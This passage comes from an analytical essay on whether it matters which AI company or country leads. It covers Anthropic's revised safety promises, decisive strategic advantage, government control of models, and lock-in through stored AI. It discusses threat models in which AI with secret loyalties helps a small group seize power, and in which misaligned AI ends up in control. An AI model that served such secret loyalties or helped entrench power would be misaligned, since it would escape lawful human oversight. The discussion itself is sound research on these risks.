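*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges made by the organisers. One is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but advertises it to investors as an advantage. This charge is well supported. Mowshowitz, who read all of Anthropic's prospectus, describes using AI to build better AI as the company's core business plan, and found that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

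The signatories also say Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety policy. Anthropic did weaken it, but "quietly" fits the 2024 footnote better than the 2026 change, which the company announced and explained at length. The organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Its record is mixed, since it asked California to soften one bill in 2024 and endorsed another in 2025.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This could be true even if Anthropic were the most careful developer, because whoever builds the most powerful systems first takes the largest risks. A somewhat more careful company in the lead may be more dangerous than a careless one two years behind.

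Anthropic's defence is that it has created a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had set out to show that a company can build AI carefully, succeed commercially and make others compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the example of people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the field.

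This defence is hard to check from outside because it depends on what rivals would have done if Anthropic had never existed. There is some evidence for it, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's. But Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied the promise might also copy its withdrawal.

### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

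The six-week delay was a surprise, because a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic also gave up some of its competitive advantage by waiting. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

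There are reasons not to make too much of it. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but not far enough, because making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent on the news, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, so investors evidently didn't expect that caution to cost them much. Outsiders mostly have to take Amodei's word that training would otherwise have started in November.

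Anthropic has slowed down voluntarily nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. A voluntary delay is still worth less to outsiders than a rule, because Anthropic chose when to stop in 2026 and will choose when to start again. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could at least work out in advance roughly what should trigger a pause, and complain if Anthropic didn't pause.

### How far to update

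Suppose you think a company is as likely to be trustworthy as not. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that trustworthy companies drop a given promise 30 per cent of the time and untrustworthy ones 60 per cent. Out of 100 companies of each type, 30 trustworthy and 60 untrustworthy ones would drop the promise. Only 30 of those 90 are trustworthy, so if your company drops the promise, your confidence that it is trustworthy should fall from one in two to one in three.

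A dropped promise that lowers the chance a company is trustworthy from even odds to one in three is a real loss of trust, but far from proof of bad faith. A second dropped promise would lower the chance to one in five, but only if it had a separate cause. Anthropic changed its policy in 2024 and again in 2026 largely because rivals might not match its safeguards, so counting the two changes separately would exaggerate the evidence. If trustworthy companies are twice as likely as untrustworthy ones to delay training voluntarily, one such delay raises the chance from one in three back to even odds.

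The reason for dropping a promise matters too. Suppose 25 of the 30 trustworthy companies openly revised the promise for a decent reason and 5 quietly broke it, while the 60 untrustworthy ones split evenly between the two. An open revision then lowers your confidence only from 50 to 45 per cent, while a quiet breach lowers it to 14 per cent.

OpenAI committed a fairly clear breach. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. People who knew the team told reporters that it never received close to that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. xAI's unannounced change of status was also closer to a breach than to a revision. Google removed its weapons pledge openly, but gave a reason that any company with military customers could use. Anthropic's 2026 change looks mostly like an open revision, because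 the company explained it at length and made it before reaching the higher thresholds. The 2024 footnote looks worse, because few people noticed how large a concession it was.

### When every company drops its promises

A habit that all AI companies share doesn't help someone decide which one to help. Suppose you are 70 per cent sure that one company is trustworthy and 50 per cent sure about its rival, and then both drop a promise. If, as before, a trustworthy company has a 30 per cent chance of doing that and an untrustworthy one has a 60 per cent chance, your confidence falls to 54 per cent in the first company and 33 per cent in the second. You trust both less, but their ranking is the same and the gap between them has hardly changed.

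If nearly all companies drop their promises, though, the 30 per cent was probably too low. Competition may be strong enough to make even trustworthy companies drop them. If 90 per cent of trustworthy companies and 95 per cent of untrustworthy ones do so, you learn almost nothing about a company's character when it drops a promise, and your confidence in it falls only from 50 to 49 per cent. But you should also expect it to keep its next promise of this kind only about 7 per cent of the time. You therefore have very little reason to rely on what its founders say they will do under pressure, even if your opinion of them has barely changed.

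This makes it less valuable to shift the lead to the company with better people, because they would often end up doing much the same as their rivals. It also makes outside enforcement more important. OpenAI made its 20 concessions to officials who can take it to court, whereas Anthropic can revise its safety policy whenever it likes, and did so four more times between February and July 2026. Someone who trusts Anthropic's founders more than Altman could still reasonably think that OpenAI is more tightly bound on the points those concessions cover.

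## How a lead in AI could become lasting control, and whose control it would be

To gain power over the far future, whoever has the best AI model would still have to pull so far ahead that rivals couldn't resist, and then hold that position for centuries or longer. In the formula, *a* is the probability that this happens and that people, rather than misaligned AI, end up in control. Along the way, command of the AI could pass from a company to a president, a foreign government or a small group of plotters.

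### Why a few months might be enough

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine". Its supporters believe that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough superiority to dominate the world.

The argument is that once AI systems can do most AI research, each generation helps to build the next one faster, so a leader with a small head start pulls further ahead every month. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons, and perhaps missile defences good enough to make nuclear deterrence useless. After that, it can order everyone else to stop developing AI and attack those who refuse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. He would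 rather the US offered China a deal at that point, with a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

In an early pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those cycles have barely begun, but there is little sign yet of such a lead. In late November 2026, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones.

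A leader might not need weapons at all. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes an economic route. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. But advanced AI would let a country turn output directly into more workers, who produce more output, so a bigger economy might grow at a faster *rate*. The essay models this with the formula

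Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's size at the start and k is a constant. In this formula, an economy's percentage growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so an economy that is twice as big has twice the growth rate. Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's output and grows at 10 per cent a year, against the follower's 5 per cent. After eight years, the leader's output is six times the follower's, and after nine and a half years it is 21 times. After ten years the formula gives the leader infinite output, so at some point before then it must stop being realistic.

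A country with less than half of world output couldn't win this way, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The US has about a quarter, but it and its allies together already have more than half, and a big lead in AI might lift the US alone above half. Forethought's essay gives more weight to a different objection, that rivals can copy the leader.

### How quickly rivals catch up

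Several sources estimate how many months rivals are behind. The research group Epoch AI compares Chinese models with American ones, and its *Open-weight models* covers models that anyone can download. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, has examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares scores on 17 tests. The lowest estimate is in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

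| Models | Months behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open models, early 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4, 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Open models on tests with public questions | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Open models on tests with private questions | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |
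| Chinese models, 2026 | 2–3 | Graylin |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen. They suggest Graylin's figure is too low. The gap may also be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of American ones.

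The rival models are also cheap. DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than a comparable small American model on five of the seven tests CAISI used, and Graylin puts the price of recent Chinese models at about a tenth that of American ones. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

American developers have led in AI for at least three years, but their lead has not become unbeatable. Graylin concludes that the race has no finish line and compares AI to the atomic bomb, on which the US had a monopoly for only four years.

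This evidence comes from a period when people still did most of the research, which limits what we can learn from it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* pointed out that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If rivals need seven months to copy a discovery, they are now seven months of progress behind. If AI made research ten times faster and copying still took seven months, they would be behind by almost six years of progress at today's pace. But the rivals would have good AI too, and could use it to copy faster. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and much of the disagreement about decisive advantage depends on this.

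Matching the leader's AI models may also not be enough to end its lead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions produced two typical outcomes. In one, copying and the slow pace of investment eroded the lead. In the other, even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen without AI that improves itself, because a leader that uses AI widely learns more from using it and can spend the profits on more data centres. In a newsletter article about the report, Sytsma adds that efficient models like DeepSeek's can close the gap in capability but not the gap in hardware. Sytsma's model assumes that AI is reliable and does what its owners want, so we can't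 use it to judge how likely either outcome is if that might be false.

A more practical difficulty with the military route is that a leader would have to use its advantage before rivals caught up, but armies adopt new software slowly. Graylin writes that approving a model for sensitive American military work can take over 12 months, and that planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a Claude model that was 20 months old. A government that wanted to exploit a six-month lead might have to launch an all-out attack with AI it had hardly tested.

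Overall, a decisive advantage looks possible but far from automatic. Forethought's essay also tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world economically, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Without that effort, American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, and workers in German factories would use its advice to build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the US richer. The essay suggests that an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian countries might do so, and that chip controls are a start. A small group that had seized power might also do so.

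### Who would command the AI

Private companies train the leading American models, but the government can influence how they are used without seizing a company. It can punish a supplier that sets conditions, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September 2026 by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

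The majority's reasoning is a problem for one argument for wanting a careful company to lead, which is that such a company might refuse to let a government use its models for repression. If the government regards the power to refuse as a security risk, it will buy from a competitor that sets no conditions. A careful company that keeps its principles then loses its say over military AI, which would matter most in a struggle for power.

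If AI began to look like a decisive weapon, the government would probably go further and take over the leading projects. So far there are only faint signs of this. On 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A task force falls far short of nationalisation, but the choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter. Less than three weeks earlier, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Any forecast of what this government would do with a decisive advantage could be out of date within a month.

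A government takeover would remove most of the difference between helping one American company and helping another, because the same president would command the AI whichever company had built it. If there is a 60 per cent chance of a takeover before lock-in, the expected benefit of helping the better company falls by up to 60 per cent. The remaining benefit after a takeover would come from whatever that company's engineers had already trained into the model, if the government left it there.

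Chinese companies are in a similar position. Graylin describes them as fierce commercial rivals rather than arms of the state, and notes that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations until the company became famous in January 2025. But Beijing can direct these companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake. It has pushed some leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, and has made companies ask permission to buy certain Nvidia chips. If a Chinese company took the lead, control of its AI might therefore pass from a founder such as Liang Wenfeng to Xi Jinping.

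Theft could move control across borders. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and a copy works as well as the original. Graylin thinks it is almost impossible to secure software as governments secure nuclear material, and mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A thief would still need huge numbers of chips to run a stolen model, and would have to continue the research to keep it from becoming obsolete. So theft would help a close rival with its own data centres far more than a small country or a criminal gang. Because models can be stolen, someone who helps an American company with poor security move faster may also be helping China move faster.

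The most dangerous change in who controls AI might come from within, if a small group, such as a president's inner circle or a few company executives, used AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear this, and think the danger is greatest if the AI obeys particular leaders instead of the law, if it has secret loyalties, or if only a few people can use the most capable systems. Amadori and colleagues are also unsure whether a state that won the AI race would remain stable internally.

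A coup at home would also make it easier to dominate other countries. A group that controlled the whole American economy through obedient AI could stop companies from selling technology abroad, which would be very hard for an elected government. This affects how to use the formula, because the events that make *a* high may also make *s* low.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a small group has a 10 per cent chance of seizing power in the leading country, and would then have a 50 per cent chance of turning the lead into lasting control, while a lawful government would have a 5 per cent chance. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 include a seizure of power, and 50 of those lead to lasting control. Of the other 900, 45 do. The country keeps its institutions in 90 per cent of all futures, but in only 45 of the 95 where its lead becomes lasting control, or about 47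 per cent. The value of *s* in the formula should be this 47 per cent.

The result depends on how well a lawful government could stop others from copying. If an alliance of democracies could use export controls to prevent copying, and this raised its chance of lasting control from 5 per cent to 30 per cent, *s* would be 84 per cent. Defenders of a democratic lead therefore need to show both that the US is unlikely to suffer a coup and that it could gain lasting control without one.

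### How control could last

People who seize great power have seldom kept it for long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could make some institutions stable for millions or even trillions of years. The paper claims only that this would be possible, not that anyone is likely to do it. To do it, a group would have to record its values exactly, have AI carry them out, and protect that AI from disruption.

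Written rules preserve values badly, because questions come up that their writers never considered. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they think of genetic engineering. But a stored AI, or perhaps one day a digital copy of a person's mind, could answer new questions as it would have when it was first stored. Keeping several copies protects it from damage. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point in the file, and the owners always accept the majority version. The chance that the majority is wrong is about 3 in 10,000 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and less than one in a billion with eleven.

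Building AI that reliably pursues the recorded values is harder, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in would require solving only an easier version of this problem, because AI about as capable as people would be enough and a ruler without rivals could use slow, expensive checks. The AI's values might still drift as it learned about the world. To check for this, the ruler could reload the original and also explain each important decision to several fresh copies in different ways to see whether they agreed. If a philosophical argument kept changing the copies' judgments, the ruler could forbid anyone to investigate it.

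An institution like this could escape the usual causes of political change. One is the death of leaders, whose successors often have different ideas. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Stored AI doesn't age, and medical progress might stop rulers from ageing too. But death may matter less than people think, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

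Rebellions usually succeed when soldiers and police join in or stand aside, which loyal AI would not do. Foreign powers ended both Nazi Germany and the Aztec empire, but a ruler who dominated the world would have no foreign enemies. Caplan thinks freer and richer countries made Soviet party members doubt their system, but no such countries would exist either. New technologies have spread new ideas, as the printing press spread Protestantism. A ruler could slow research or outlast it, because there may eventually be no major technologies left to invent.

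Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes several other ways early events could have permanent effects. Most future minds will probably be artificial, and whoever creates them may be able to choose their preferences. A dictator could then create subjects who sincerely love the regime and don't need to be watched. People might also edit their own minds, for example to make their religious faith unshakeable. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever reaches one first could keep it indefinitely.

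A ruler wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", the point at which a ruler can use each period in power to secure a longer one. Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first ten years, a 5 per cent chance in the next 20, a 2.5 per cent chance in the next 40, and so on. Its chance of lasting forever is about 81 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk every decade, its chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about 1 in 38,000. Past regimes are therefore a poor guide to how long such a government would last, since none of them could keep reducing its own risk.

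### Doubts about lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that people could store values and prevent disruption, but less confident that they could create AI that stays loyal. Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if people never learn to do that but build ever more powerful AI anyway. They still think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the risk of meeting a more powerful alien civilisation.

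People may not want this. Perhaps hardly anyone would set up an institution with a goal they couldn't later change, and perhaps most people would come to hold similar values after enough reflection. But rulers could gain lasting control without planning it from the start. MacAskill expects many of them to extend their power a little at a time, because power helps them protect whatever they value.

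Lock-in could also leave room for change. A constitution enforced by AI might permanently forbid dictatorship and weapons of mass destruction while leaving other matters to voters. Whoever commanded the AI at the time would still have to decide what it should count as a free election, and that decision might matter more than anything voters chose later.

The argument for permanent control of the whole world also rests on a more basic assumption, that either one power will dominate or most of the powerful countries will reach an agreement. If rivals stay within a year of each other, no single country may achieve dominance. MacAskill points out that a country could still lock in its own system at home, and that this could last if defence remained easier than attack. China could do this without leading in AI, just as it could automate repression without leading. The leading country might then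 get a larger share of the resources in space without deciding how its rivals live. If a lead meant controlling 60 per cent of those resources instead of 40 per cent, it would be worth only a fifth of *d*.

### When lock-in happens

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, they point out, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours. New weapons and claims to territory in space would force such decisions in quick succession, while elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now.

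If those decisions come in 2028, they will fall largely to people who already have power, including Trump, Xi and a few chief executives. Their characters and advisers would matter more than the average record of democracies or one-party states. If the decisions come in 2050, few of today's leaders will still be in charge. The US or China might have a different system of government, given how often powerful states have changed theirs, and today's leading AI companies might have new owners or no longer exist.

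Early choices could matter a great deal even if lock-in comes late. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have shaped the very long-run future, if the US wins the AI race and builds the founders' liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces. The start of lock-in may also be hard to notice. For example, a government might introduce mass surveillance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, and later find that the surveillance also protects it from its opponents.

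The argument that elections and courts make the US a better leader holds only if lock-in comes late enough for those institutions to stop or replace a bad president, but early enough that they still work. Someone who expects lock-in within two years should mostly compare the people now in charge in Washington and Beijing. Someone who expects it in 40 years has to compare two future governments, and knows little about either except what their countries are like today.

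## Arguments that the outcome would be similar whoever leads

The United States and China have different institutions and, in some respects, different values. Those differences matter for the far future only if they still affect events long after one country has won, and they might not. Any ruler might eventually reach the same moral conclusions, or competition and technology might push every society in the same direction. People who disagree might bargain their way to a future that suits them all. Or the AI might take control, in which case people's values would no longer shape the future.

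### Would every ruler come to the same moral view?

Suppose a ruler has AI advisers that are far better at ethics than any human philosopher. They correct the ruler's factual mistakes, find contradictions in the ruler's beliefs, and offer arguments that might have taken people thousands of years to discover. If there are moral truths, good enough advisers should find them. Xi Jinping, an American president and the head of an AI company would then all end up wanting the same future, so it wouldn't matter which of them was in charge.

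Will MacAskill has been surprised by how many people, including some who doubt that objective moral truths exist, think there would be quite a good chance of a near-best future even if a single person ruled the whole world.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine *moral convergence*, the tendency, if there is one, of people with different starting values to reach the same view of what is good. They think it could produce a very good future by itself only if most people with power reached the same view, the view was correct, and those people acted on it. Acting on it may be the hardest part, since many people already believe they should give more to charity but don't.

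You don't need to know whether the shared view would be correct to choose between leaders. If Washington and Beijing both came to hold the same mistaken view and acted on it, *d* would be zero, because the mistake would affect the value of the future equally whichever of them led.

Some evidence suggests that moral views converge. People all over the world agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many moral disputes are disagreements about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Attitudes to slavery and to women have also improved over the last few centuries.

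MacAskill and Moorhouse find this evidence weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them while wanting quite different things in the end. For example, one person might think that only pleasure matters, and another that what matters is getting what you want. Both support hospitals today. With advanced technology, the first might alter minds to feel almost pure bliss, with hardly any wants left to satisfy, and the second might think those minds had lost nearly everything of value.

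People also adopt moral views under pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when, under pressure from the US government, its president said he had received a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If values often converge in this way, who leads matters a great deal, because everyone else will converge on the leader's values.

Moral progress may be partly an illusion too. People judge the past by present values, so history naturally seems to lead towards those values. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which everyone watching a sunset from a beach sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them. Much of the real progress also came from groups that could protest and strike. Chickens can't do either, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Future digital minds might not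 even want to protest if their makers had trained them to enjoy servitude.

### Two walkers

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. If two people start from the same spot and walk in directions that differ by 10 degrees, they will be less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Real thinkers probably change direction along the way. If each takes a random path, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection leaves them 10 times as far apart. In either case, AI advisers that let people reflect for the equivalent of a million years would increase moral disagreement.

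The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place. If reflection tends to lead people towards moral truth, as a slope leads walkers to the bottom of a valley, then longer reflection would bring their views closer together. The comparison therefore illustrates how reflection could drive people apart without providing evidence that it would.

Their main argument is meant to hold whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they will probably seem strange, even alien, to most people, and a ruler might learn them and not care. If believing a moral truth always gives a person some motive to act on it, a ruler who likes the present arrangements might instead prefer not to learn them.

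If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why reflection would lead different people to the same conclusions. Even two people who both want the greatest total happiness would have to agree on which kinds of mind and which experiences contain the most of it, and no fact would settle the question.

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) describe the belief that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics as an optional and doubtful axiom. One side in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026) holds that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered a general idea of goodness, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations.

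A ruler also has to want honest advice. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and someone who has just seized power alone may be surrounded by flatterers, some of them AI. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) suggests that a few dozen powerful people who disagree would challenge each other's views much better than one ruler's staff could. Even good advice may have limits. Stefan Torges of Forethought wrote in November 2026 that "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming".

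The argument from convergence fails if rulers refuse to reflect, or if reflection leads them to different values. But *d* could still be small. If long reflection changed Xi's and an American president's values in ways nobody can predict, an outsider today would have no reason to prefer either leader. *d* is large only if the leaders' starting values predict their final ones and one set of final values is much better than the other. Somebody who favours the US because it is more tolerant is assuming that some of this tolerance will survive reflection.

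### Competition

Competition, rather than anyone's choice, may determine the future. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is farming, which spread through competitive pressure without a collective decision to give up foraging.

Advanced technology could make such pressure much stronger. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines people who copy their minds into computers and compete for work. One of these minds might pay a specialised program to do its arithmetic, another to talk for it, and a third to make its personal decisions. Minds that did these things themselves would be less efficient, and over time they would lose to their rivals. Eventually the economy might be full of highly capable systems, with nobody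 conscious left to enjoy what they produce. In Bostrom's other scenario the workers stay conscious, but art, friendship and play disappear because they take time away from work. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and only wants to undermine the belief that evolution naturally leads to better things.

In *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), the economist Robin Hanson applies this reasoning to governments. He expects our distant descendants to know that they simply value having more descendants, because those who want this most clearly will have the most. He thinks this desire would spread under a democratic world government, where evolution would favour people who gain influence over the government, and also under a dictator, where it would favour people who win the dictator's support.

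Suppose that people who care only about multiplying increase their wealth 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else. If they start with 10 per cent of the world's wealth, they will have half of it after about 110 years. If a better leader had limited their starting share to 1 per cent, they would need about 230 years. The better leader would delay the outcome by about 120 years, which is very little if the future lasts for millions of years.

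A patient person who loves music could try to beat this process by working as hard as any rival for a thousand years, getting rich, and then spending everything on music. But they would have to use some of their resources to make sure that all their copies and successors still loved music by then, and rivals who don't care what their successors want could skip that. Nobody knows how much this would take, though it might be very little if stored AI can preserve values as efficiently as some researchers hope.

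Assadi thinks a world government, strong cooperation between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders could each stop competitive pressure in principle. Bostrom prefers a *singleton*, a world with one independent decision-maker at the highest level, because it could tax ruthless efficiency and subsidise the activities that make life worth living. Hanson agrees that a strong civilisation-wide government could halt evolution, but expects such a government to decay slowly.

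The competition argument therefore no longer applies once somebody gains lasting control. Since *d* is the difference between futures that somebody does control, competition can't make *d* small. It is instead a reason to think that *a*, the chance of gaining such control, is small, which also reduces the benefit of shifting the lead.

This argument also challenges the fear that a Chinese lead would be worse because an authoritarian government is keener to make its power permanent. People with this fear assume that a future nobody controls would be better than one China's rulers control. But if Bostrom's empty economy results when nobody is in control, even a harsh government that kept conscious beings around might be preferable, and its determination to stay in power would count in its favour.

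### Technology and wealth

A related argument is that a society's technology and wealth determine its values. Farming arose separately in the Middle East, China and Mexico, and kings, taxes and organised religion followed in all three. Industry made parents want fewer children in countries with very different cultures. If advanced AI has equally strong effects, it might give Americans and Chinese people similar values whoever built it first.

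The best-known version of this argument is modernisation theory, which links liberal values to wealth, but the surveys of Canada and Hong Kong give it only limited support. North and South Korea had access to much the same technology after 1945 but became very different countries.

Even if the theory explains the past, it may not apply to a world with advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that liberal values may have spread because liberal societies did better economically. A modern economy needs educated people who can move, argue and start businesses. Once AI does the work, a government can become rich without them. Technology might still make the US and China more alike, but perhaps by leading both to rely on automated police.

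MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that the first country to industrialise influenced everyone's values. They think modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. If that is true, the country that leads in AI could have just as much influence.

Elites in different countries already share many values. Hanson argues in *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Overcoming Bias) that officials and prominent organisations around the world now belong to a single culture, so their policies converge without a world government. But he expects this culture to decline and others to replace it, so the current convergence is weak evidence about the far future. Technology would make it irrelevant who leads only if it allowed just one workable kind of society, and so far it has usually allowed several.

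### Bargains between people who disagree

Even if people keep different values, they may be able to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The collector has a tiny share of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. In the same way, people who love nature might keep the Earth while people who want to create as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. If such deals are common, it matters less which group starts out with more power, as long as the weaker one has something to offer.

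These deals work badly when both sides want everything. A person who has satisfied all ordinary wishes may start to collect galaxies for their own sake, and two collectors can't both own the same galaxy. Similar values don't necessarily help. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two people who care about worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

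There is a way around this if everyone also cares a little about the same thing, such as the existence of happy civilisations. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g,

where x is what they spend on their own basic needs, y is what they spend on simulated copies of themselves, and g is what the whole world spends on goods that everyone values. People in this example value a dollar's worth of their own copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar's worth of the shared good.

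| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Copies of themselves | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Once a person has spent x dollars on basic needs, one more dollar adds 1/(2√x) to their satisfaction. At $400 this is 0.025, the same as a dollar spent on copies, so a lone ruler spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on copies. But if 10 billion people agree to contribute equally to a shared good, each dollar a person gives means 10 billion dollars for that good, which adds 0.05 to the person's satisfaction, twice what a dollar of copies would. Everyone therefore spends only $100 on basic needs, where the last dollar also adds 0.05, and gives the rest to the shared good.

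The benefits of trade seem to depend heavily on how many people share power, so trade doesn't show that the leader is irrelevant. *The value of moral diversity* gives a simple model. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 wants to use distant galaxies in the best possible way, another 1 in 10,000 wants them for something incompatible, and everyone else is happy with what is nearby. With a single ruler, the expected value of the future is 0.01 per cent of the maximum. With seven rulers, the size of China's Politburo Standing Committee, it is 0.07 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 43 per cent. More people beyond that hardly help. Forethought admits that those frequencies are guesses. The model also treats the people in power as a random sample, but a group that seizes power together will usually be much more alike than that.

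If power would stay widely shared under an American lead but not under a Chinese one, that would be a strong argument that *d* is large. The argument would give no reason to prefer an American lead that ended in a coup.

Sharing power helps only under some assumptions. People who share power have to cooperate to fund shared goods, and each would rather let the others pay, so Forethought thinks governments would probably have to collect taxes for them. Many people today give roughly the same share of their income to good causes whatever those causes achieve. If future people do too, the number of them in charge makes no difference. And if personal wishes are modest, a dictator might do better, since satisfying one person leaves more resources for everything else than satisfying 10 billion.

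An argument called evidential cooperation in large worlds might persuade even a lone ruler to fund shared goods. If the universe is large enough, it may contain vast numbers of beings who make decisions much as the ruler does but have different private wishes. When the ruler funds something they all value, that is evidence that the others are funding it too, on their own worlds. If rulers accepted this argument, it would matter much less who held power on Earth. But few politicians seem likely to accept it, and it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice.

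### Threats

People who can make binding deals can also make binding threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to torture millions of them unless Bob hands over his property. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses, and would have been better off if Alice had never existed. Decent people are less likely to make such threats, so they might lose much of what they own even if nobody ever carries one out.

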